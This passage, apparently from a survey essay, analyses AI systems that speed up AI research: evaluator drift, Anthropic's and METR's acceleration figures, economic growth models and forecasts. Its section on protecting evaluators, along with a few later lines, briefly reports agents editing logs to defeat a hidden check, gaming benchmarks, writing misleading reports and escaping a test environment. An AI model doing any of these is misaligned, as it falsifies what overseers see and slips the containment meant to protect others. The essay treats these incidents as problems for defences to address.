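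These gains come with the loss of a fixed standard. Scores for writers and provers can't be compared across epochs, so a rising curve no longer shows progress. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) acknowledges that "improvement" means nothing if the target merely drifts. The anchor prevents some of this drift, but it tests the evaluator on known examples, while the search uses the evaluator on new work that may look quite different. The anchor also limits the evaluator to what the known answers can measure.

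For coding, a fixed held-out test still determines whether the final agent is better, so the evolving reviewer can waste effort but can't make a failed agent pass. For papers, the final judges are also language models, and the evidence is much weaker. Where possible, making the test harder under the same scoring rule may be safer than evolving the reviewer. In another of the team's experiments, a simulated robot learned to walk past increasingly large obstacles. All five searches then produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without the obstacles.

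### Protecting the evaluator

The most basic defence is an evaluator that the loop can't write to. It needs to run in a separate environment, with its own copy of the answers, and return only a score. The protection has to cover everything the score depends on. The Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a hidden check because it could edit the logs the check relied on, and AIDE²'s patch shows that even a careful design can leave this kind of access open by accident. The problem extends beyond small research systems. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that three separate benchmarks detected frontier agents gaming their scores in 2026.

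Hidden tests are the next defence, but they become less reliable with use because every decision based on a hidden score reveals a little about the test. Researchers therefore need a separate held-out test for the final result. They can also remove shortcuts from the tests in advance. When Anthropic built coding tests for automated researchers, it balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess the label from how hard the problem looked. Similarly, the fifty invoices in the example above needed to include some on which the largest figure is not the amount due.

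Independent replication protects against misleading reports, such as those that agents wrote in InnovationEval. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) builds replication into its scoring. An agent has four hours to improve a training algorithm, guided by an approximate measure, and may submit only changes to the source code. The benchmark then trains a new model from a clean start and scores it with a hidden evaluator. In 43 percent of cases, the changed algorithm did worse than the original. Some of these failures are probably honest mistakes, but a loop that relied on the agents' own measurements might have kept many of the harmful changes.

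Replications of a joint loop's results should also test the model and harness separately. Researchers can run the trained model in the old harness and in a few harnesses it wasn't trained with, and run the new harness with other models, all on held-out tasks. A sharp drop in score doesn't prove gaming, because a model and harness can also become specialised to each other without it. But if they do well only together, and only on the loop's own test, the score is probably weak evidence of real improvement.

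The last defence is to make every change reversible. A joint loop has to save each version of the harness together with the weights it ran with, because restoring last week's harness with this week's weights may create an untested combination. It should also record which evaluator produced each score, so that if researchers find a fault in an evaluator, they can discard everything that depended on it, as the Red Queen system does automatically.

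Restoring files can't undo what an agent has done to other people's systems, so the loop also needs to run in isolation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment. By September, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) had counted three major incidents of this kind.

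## What AI companies report and outsiders have measured

Most of the loops described so far run on small models or public benchmarks, so other researchers can repeat them. AI companies run theirs on unreleased models and private code, and outsiders know about them mostly from figures the companies choose to publish.

Some of the companies' statements are forecasts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that one was a few years away. Google has also measured how much AlphaEvolve reduced Gemini's training time and reported a small cut, but that result dates from May 2025. Anthropic has published detailed figures on its daily work, and in August 2026 it let an outside evaluator examine some of the data behind them.

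### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

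These figures measure only code output. A line that changes how a model trains counts the same as a line in a harness or in billing software. The figures also include some work that would never have happened without AI. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic didn't save four years of labour, though, because without Claude it would probably have left most of those errors unfixed.

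A test that Anthropic runs on every new model is much closer to the loops in earlier sections. Claude receives the training code for a small model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The starting code evidently leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic's own training code, which engineers have already tuned, would presumably gain far less.

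Claude agents have also carried out a whole research project, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. As with the alignment agents, the score was the share of a possible improvement that they achieved, in this case the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97 percent. If the gap ran from 60 to 80 percent accuracy, the researchers would have reached 64.6 percent and the agents 79.4 percent. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working a normal week put in perhaps 80 hours, so part of the agents' lead may come from making more attempts. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

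### What people still decide

In that project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic describes its research in general in much the same way, saying that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is considerably worse at choosing goals.

To test whether its models' judgement is improving, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64 percent. This difference is fairly good evidence of progress. But Anthropic deliberately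 picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so the 51 percent doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 had matched their judgement overall.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies track how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that, on the first measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. The figure was under 1 percent in February. Both percentages are estimates that use ratings from Anthropic's own models, and Claude did the work under human supervision. A company that distinguished leading from assisting differently could get a very different percentage for the same work.

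One objection is that people still make the decisions that matter most. Anthropic replies that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart. It says most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It adds that even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. This argument seems right for refining known methods, but the InnovationEval agents did much worse at inventing a new one. How much automation speeds up research depends on how often progress requires new methods, and nobody has measured this.

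Staff report larger productivity gains than any of the measured results would justify. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In METR's early 2025 experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Today's models are far better, but people may still misjudge their effect on productivity.

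### Eight times the code

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much more research gets done if engineers merge eight times as much code. He wanted to find the researcher uplift, U. An uplift of 3 means that AI helps as much as letting every researcher do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, three times as fast.

The simplest version of the argument treats research output Y as a product of code C and everything else O:

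Y = C<sup>β</sup> × O<sup>1−β</sup>

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If code output rises by a factor M and the other work stays the same, then

U = M<sup>β</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> = 2.83

Eight times the code thus gives a little under three times the research. The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between coding and other work. Economists describe this with a number σ, which is low when each is nearly useless without the other and high when either can largely replace the other. Kwa worked out what an eightfold rise in code would imply for different values:

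| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how useful extra code is on its own. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding. Code output can then rise eightfold only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If extra code is very useful, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up produces the same eightfold rise.

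This stability is partly a coincidence. In Kwa's approximation, the effect of σ on the uplift is proportional to

−ln M + (ln M)<sup>2</sup> / 2

which is zero when M is about 7.4 and only 0.08 when M is 8. At M = 20 it is about 1.5, and moving σ from 1 to 1.5 would change the estimate by roughly 20 percent. As code output keeps growing, it will tell us less about research unless someone also measures how researchers spend their time.

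### Why the extra code may be worth less

The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, and most of the argument fails without that assumption. Suppose each experiment needs fixed amounts of code and thought, and that coding and thinking each used to take half of researchers' time. Even if coding became instantaneous, researchers could run only twice as many experiments, so they would need only twice as much code. Kwa concludes that extra code must be more useful than this example implies, since code output rose eightfold. But one could just as well conclude that experiments do need fixed amounts of code and thought, and that most of the new code contributes nothing to research.

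At least some of the extra code probably contributes little. One reason is that AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase would be about 4.4 times. With that figure, Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08 instead of 2.33 to 2.66.

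Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more than about a factor of two in the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 and 8 times within two quarters, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. This argument works well for code that somebody reads, but researchers who produce a great deal of code may stop reading it, in which case nothing keeps the files short.

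People also use AI to write code that they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for one check. Such code has some value, but much less per line than code they would have written anyway. Researchers may write it partly because it's fun. Some of Anthropic's new code also goes into products, where it can win customers without speeding up research.

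Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks these effects together could undo the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 in the simple formula. Rush also objects more generally that no single metric can settle the matter at this stage. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, which assumes a speed-up only in coding. A modest 1.3-fold speed-up in the other half of the work would raise the simple estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

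Anthropic could settle part of this dispute with data it already has, by removing the unnecessary lines from samples of human and AI code and comparing what remains.

Even a correct figure for researchers wouldn't be the figure for progress, because experiments also need computing. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

speed of R&D = labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>

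If researchers become 2.83 times as productive with the same computing power, progress is 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace requires them to be about 3.5 times as productive. This is how Anthropic could report in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress even though its researchers worked more than twice as fast. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research estimates that doubling the pace requires staff to be about 5 times as productive, and doubts that Anthropic's staff had reached even 4 times.

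### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to ignore the code and measure how quickly the models improve. METR tried this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, though Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they didn't have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

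The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
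| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, it now rises by about 19. The 95 percent interval covers only the statistical noise in one analysis. The wider range in the third row reflects reasonable disagreement about how to do the analysis, and its lower end shows barely any acceleration. METR judged the overall speed to be about 2 times, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the staff who worked on the assessment held this view, so it was apparently not unanimous.

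Including unreleased models changes the result. The estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

The lower figure for all developers is harder to interpret, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would not necessarily make 1.9 too high. METR also warns that models are approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, and that the results concern well-specified tasks, which may not be a good guide to general ability.

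Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." They cover estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research speed, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

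METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where they would most like to see the data, though none of this suggests that the findings are wrong.

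Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. Its public risk report in August said the speed-up had "not yet" reached a factor of 2, while the private version called it plausible that the speed-up had already passed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

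### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress can speed up without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its index of AI capabilities began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 3, released a month earlier, could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, so it is very unlikely to have caused the speedup.

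METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Its reasons are redacted, so this figure has much less public support than the 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause of the acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably influenced the first part, in late 2025. It also found that, without human help, AI can't yet produce major advances in the core work of training models, although according to researchers there are "signs of life".

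The 80 percent applies only to the increase in speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18. AI would therefore have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. This estimate is rough because 1.9 is an average over a year in which AI's share was rising.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but companies also use compute to test ideas, and this R&D compute can grow separately. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses the same formula as Kwa, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If both grow by the same factor, labour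 accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up in logarithmic terms. AI's share is then 55 percent of METR's figure of 80 percent, or 44 percent.

Whether that is the right way to count depends on the question. By the formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling R&D compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. The remaining 0.17 of the gain comes from the interaction between them, and no rule for dividing it up is obviously correct. If Anthropic bought more compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused that purchase too, and METR's larger share may be a fair answer to "what would have happened without AI?" Tadepalli's share is more useful to a government that wants to know what would happen if it limited R&D compute.

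Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons in the opposite direction from Kwa. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts with a doubling of progress and asks how much faster researchers must be working to produce it:

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and compute growth stayed the same, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 times.
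2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't grow faster, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times.

In informal reports, Anthropic staff put their uplift at about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is only weak support because both numbers are very uncertain and self-reports have been wrong before. Tadepalli's point also affects the second step, because more experiment compute lowers the uplift that researchers need. With Greenblatt's formula and the 1.6-fold acceleration calculated above, an uplift of about 2.4 would be enough. The benchmark data are therefore consistent both with researchers who work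 a little over twice as fast and with researchers who work ten times as fast, and the evidence that might distinguish between them is largely redacted.

### Weights or harness

None of these measures separates the effect of better weights from the effect of a better harness. A count of merged lines doesn't record what the code was for. The 26 percent figure estimates how much work Claude led, regardless of what that work changed. Benchmark scores come closer, but each score measures a model running in a harness, and either could have improved since last year. METR's public figures also don't break down the acceleration by stage of training.

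Dividing the gain between training and the harness would require four scores, as in the earlier comparison of joint loops: the October 2025 and October 2026 models, each tested in the 2025 and 2026 harnesses. The gain from the newer model could depend heavily on the harness, because companies now train their models to work in the harnesses they ship. If so, the share of the gain that came from training would have no single correct value.

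It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement as a researcher came from the model and how much from its harness. Anthropic says code output per engineer began to climb faster at two points. The first was in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to paste in. That was largely a change in the harness, although the models were improving as well. The second was in 2026, when the models began to work by themselves for much longer, probably more because of training. But a model can't work for hours without a harness that manages its context and tools, and such a harness would probably have done little for the 2024 model.

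Anthropic already gives every new model the same training-speed test, so it could run Opus 4 and Mythos Preview in both an early version of Claude Code and the current one. Comparing the four averages would show how much of the rise from 3 to 52 times came from the model, how much from the harness, and how much appeared only when both had changed.

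## What the loops imply for the pace of progress

A new model can speed up its maker's research only after a training run of weeks or months, which limits how quickly one improvement can lead to the next. Harness changes avoid this delay. Lee and colleagues' harness search typically took a few hours, and Weco's loop rewrote a research agent in eight days. A forecast that counts only new models therefore omits any gains from harness changes made between them.

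Suppose a company releases a model every twelve weeks, and each week an edit to the harness makes its research agents 3 percent more productive. By the time the next model arrives, the agents are 43 percent more productive without any change to their weights. But weekly gains of 3 percent are hard to sustain. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proves that if the quality of a system's work has a maximum, the gains from repeated revision can't add up to more than the distance to that maximum, so they must eventually shrink towards zero.

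Running more agents doesn't get around this. Picking the best answer from several agents only reaches the best agent's limit sooner. Majority voting can beat the best agent if different agents get different tasks wrong. But in a test of 30 agents built on two Claude models, a majority failed on 23 of 55 software repairs. Harness edits can therefore make feedback faster, but at some point progress requires better weights. In principle, a joint loop can supply both.

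### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing a harness change with a better-trained model requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute it would have taken to reach the improved performance without the change. Suppose the invoice model reads 31 of 50 invoices correctly, and a new harness raises this to 36. If reaching 36 with the old harness would have taken five times the training compute, the gain, C′/C, is 5.

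Davidson and colleagues reviewed tools, prompts, agent harnesses and small amounts of extra training. Most techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning, where needed, usually took less than 1 percent of the original training compute. An agent harness called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but it used about 80 times as much compute per task.

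These figures are old, and they were rough even when they were new. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' experiments, and many are lower bounds. Each gain also applies only to the task it was measured on. The decimal comma fix may help with German invoices as much as five times the training compute would, but it doesn't help with legal memos. More training compute would probably have helped with both.

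The gain can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C), defined so that the new method trained with compute C / f(C) matches the old method trained with compute C. If f is 1.2 for a five-minute run and 4 for a full-size one, a loop that tests only five-minute runs will badly underestimate the gain. A method can also help more in short runs than in full-size ones, as with the small batches that *AutoScientists* found.

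*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which has the newest results on harnesses, compares adding a harness with upgrading the model. AI agents wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini. All the harnesses improved the model substantially, and the best sometimes helped more than switching to the full GPT-5.4. But the larger model ran without a harness, and a company could give it a good one too, so this doesn't show that a company should choose harness work over training.

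### Do harness gains last?

If each new model makes earlier harness work redundant, the gains from that work don't accumulate. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives some evidence for this from SWE-bench. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 percent depending on the harness. With Claude Opus 4.5, a harness of about 100 lines scored 76.8 percent and a much more elaborate one scored 77.6 percent.

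The gap narrowed partly because a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. But the relative reduction in failures also shrank. With the older model, the best harness had 30 percent fewer failures than the worst, while with the newer model, the elaborate harness had only 3 percent fewer than the simple one. These comparisons are not like for like, because the simple, 100-line harness may be a good one, and the survey has no score for the weakest of the old harnesses with Opus 4.5.

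*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) predicted before testing that more capable models would depend less on their harness. The Claude results showed the opposite. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model tested, varied by 28 points across three harnesses, more than that of either smaller Claude model. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. The 28-point figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as wrong answers halves it. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made them depend more on the harness.

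In a later experiment, even a small change to a general-purpose harness helped GPT-5.6 Sol. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports higher average scores in all four ARC-AGI-3 set-ups and in seven of eight maze comparisons, but mixed results on command-line tasks. The modified harness also used more tokens, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better use of information rather than extra computing.

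A gain that doesn't last can still speed up research for a while. If a harness makes a company's research 20 percent faster for twelve weeks, and the next model would have been just as fast without it, the company has gained 2.4 weeks of work. If the advantage carries over to the new model, research starts the next twelve weeks at the higher speed, and the gains can compound.

A joint loop makes absorption harder to interpret. *Co-Harness* fine-tunes its model on traces from a repaired harness, so part of the harness's gain ends up in the weights. The harness might then barely matter in a later test, and the work on it might look wasted even though it improved the training data. To check whether the harness work helped in this way, a company would have to train the next model twice, with and without the traces from the better harness.

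### Research that stays slow

Even a lasting improvement speeds up only the work it applies to. If a share s of research runs k times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole runs

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. With s = 0.6 and k = 10, the result is 2.2. Making the automated part infinitely fast raises it only to 2.5, because the remaining 40 percent takes as long as before. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law.

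The formula also gives a reason to automate both kinds of change. Suppose that work on harnesses takes 20 percent of a company's research time and work on training recipes takes 40 percent. Making only harness work ten times faster speeds up research by a factor of 1.22. Making only training-recipe work ten times faster speeds it up by a factor of 1.56. Automating both gives a factor of 2.2, more than the 1.9 from multiplying the two separate factors, because each removes a delay that would otherwise limit the gain from the other.

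This assumes that research consists of fixed amounts of each kind of work. Kwa's formula from the previous section lets extra output of one kind partly make up for a shortage of another, and it would give 10<sup>0.6</sup>, or 4.0, for the same s and k. A realistic figure is probably between 2.2 and 4.0, depending on whether checking gets faster too. Testing can take most of the tokens a harness loop uses for improvement, so faster proposals alone may not help much.

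### When improvement feeds on itself

The bottleneck formula describes a single speed-up. The argument about an intelligence explosion concerns whether one speed-up leads to another, which economists study with growth models. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much a company gets out of a fixed amount of compute. S includes both training methods and harnesses. A common assumption is

growth rate of S ∝ R<sup>a</sup> × S<sup>−b</sup>

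where R is research effort, a is the return to more effort, and b is how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as good can do roughly twice as much research. R is then proportional to S, and

growth rate of S ∝ S<sup>a−b</sup>

Progress speeds up if a is greater than b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, each doubling of S takes 93 percent as long as the one before, so the pace doubles after ten doublings. With a = 0.4 and the same b, each doubling takes 107 percent as long as the one before, and the pace halves after ten doublings. A difference of 0.2 in a can therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, and nobody has measured a or b that precisely.

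Full automation therefore does not guarantee Good's intelligence explosion. If a is less than b, a company could remove every human researcher and still see progress slow down. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can slow per unit of effort without slowing over time. Each improvement can take more work than the last but less time, if the amount of research grows fast enough.

If a is greater than b, the simple formula also predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible. When the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 93 percent as long, they all fit into about seven and a half years. Growth would hit physical limits long before then, so Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulated growth with limits. They assumed that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of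 ten after AI takes over AI research, with compute held constant.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60 percent chance that AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it makes at least ten. A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at the recent pace. The paper attributes about half of that progress to better software, so three years of total progress from software alone would take about six years' worth of software improvement at the recent pace.

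### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI is enough to keep progress speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Their estimate has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency (how little training compute a given capability takes) and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each 1 percent of extra research effort has therefore gone with about 1 percent of extra efficiency.
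2. Multiplying efficiency by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported in early 2026. Since 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4, each point corresponds to a 9 percent productivity gain, which is below the 15 percent threshold. They also think the fourfold figure is too high and that the productivity gain per point is rising.

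The 9 percent is generous, because the survey asked about people's output, and research also needs computing. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, four times the labour gives only 2.1 times the research effort, or about 5 percent per point. However, the 15 percent threshold may be too high. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency has improved tenfold a year when every part of model development counts. Using that estimate in the first step, with research inputs still tripling, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent. The answer then depends on whether a point is worth 5 percent or 9, so the calculation doesn't show which side of the threshold AI companies are on.

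In *Economics of recursive self improvement*, a July 2026 METR note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham come to a similar view. They describe several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

One possibility in the paper is a "growth spurt", in which progress is fast at first, then almost stops. If two processes each use half of a company's compute and AI can improve only one of them, making that one 100 times more efficient cuts total compute by 49.5 percent, which slightly less than doubles overall efficiency. Some parts of the software are also close to a natural limit. If a kernel already runs at 50 percent of what the hardware allows, no loop can more than double its speed.

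SIA's harness edits stalled in much this way on the kernel task, and training then produced a far faster kernel. Being able to change both the harness and the weights should make such spurts last longer, but they would still end if further progress required something neither change can supply, such as new data from the outside world.

An acceleration could also stay limited to a narrow set of skills. A loop that gets better at optimising training code needs only the skills that optimisation requires, so models could improve quickly at those while improving slowly at work that is harder to score. In the longer run, revenue from better models adds another feedback path by paying for more chips.

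### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

The growth model assumed that research effort doubles whenever software does. This is plausible for thinking and coding, since more efficient AI can do more of both on the same chips. But testing a training method requires training a model, and if experiments need compute that the company doesn't have, extra ideas will have to wait to be tested.

Suppose research effort is labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>, as in the formula Kwa and Tadepalli use, and the company's compute for experiments stays fixed. Doubling the software level then multiplies effort by 1.46 instead of 2, and a falls from 0.6 to 0.33. With b = 0.5, each doubling takes about 113 percent as long as the previous one, instead of 93 percent. If labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, adding labour has no effect, and each doubling takes 141 percent as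 long as the previous one.

Better software can relieve some of the chip shortage, because a more efficient training method reduces the computing power each experiment needs. This works if small experiments reliably predict how a method will perform on large models. If researchers have to test a method at close to full size, each test uses a large share of the company's chips even if the method is efficient.

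Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. Two versions of the same economic model gave opposite results. One of the main uncertainties is whether experiments have to get larger as the largest models do.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two errors in earlier work with opposite implications. Some analyses underestimated how fast software has been improving, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. They also ignored methods whose benefits appear mainly in large training runs. If such methods account for much of the improvement, progress would slow unless training runs kept growing, however many agents were looking for new ideas.

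Most research loops that change a model rely on small experiments, so they can't find methods that help only at larger scales. Harness loops avoid this problem because they train nothing, but running the solver takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The compute these agents use is not available for training experiments unless the company buys more chips.

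METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before has changed some views on the pace of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than it had seemed. Davidson also argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks in the second stage, but that a bottleneck could still appear later.

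That argument depends on how much Anthropic's research compute grew in the same period. If compute grew along with labour, as Tadepalli suspects, the speed-up doesn't show what labour could have achieved alone. Even in the fixed-proportions model, progress can double when both inputs double. Anthropic could resolve this question by publishing how much compute it used for experiments.

Even plentiful labour and compute may be hard to use all at once. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the methods for dividing work and combining the results. People have usually developed such methods fast enough, but AI labour could increase too suddenly for them to keep up. Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example of a method for dividing work. Such teams are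 a kind of harness, so changing the harness could relieve a bottleneck that a smarter model alone would not.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) and METR's *Notes*, which include a model by Kwa, deal with the automation of research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) covers both automation and its consequences. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss an intelligence explosion. OpenAI has its own target.

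| Date | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Kwa | AI has automated 99 percent of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| May 2026 | Clark | AI could build its own successor without people | At least 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Patel | AI is as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| November 2026 | Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20 percent |
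| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same | Above 50 percent |
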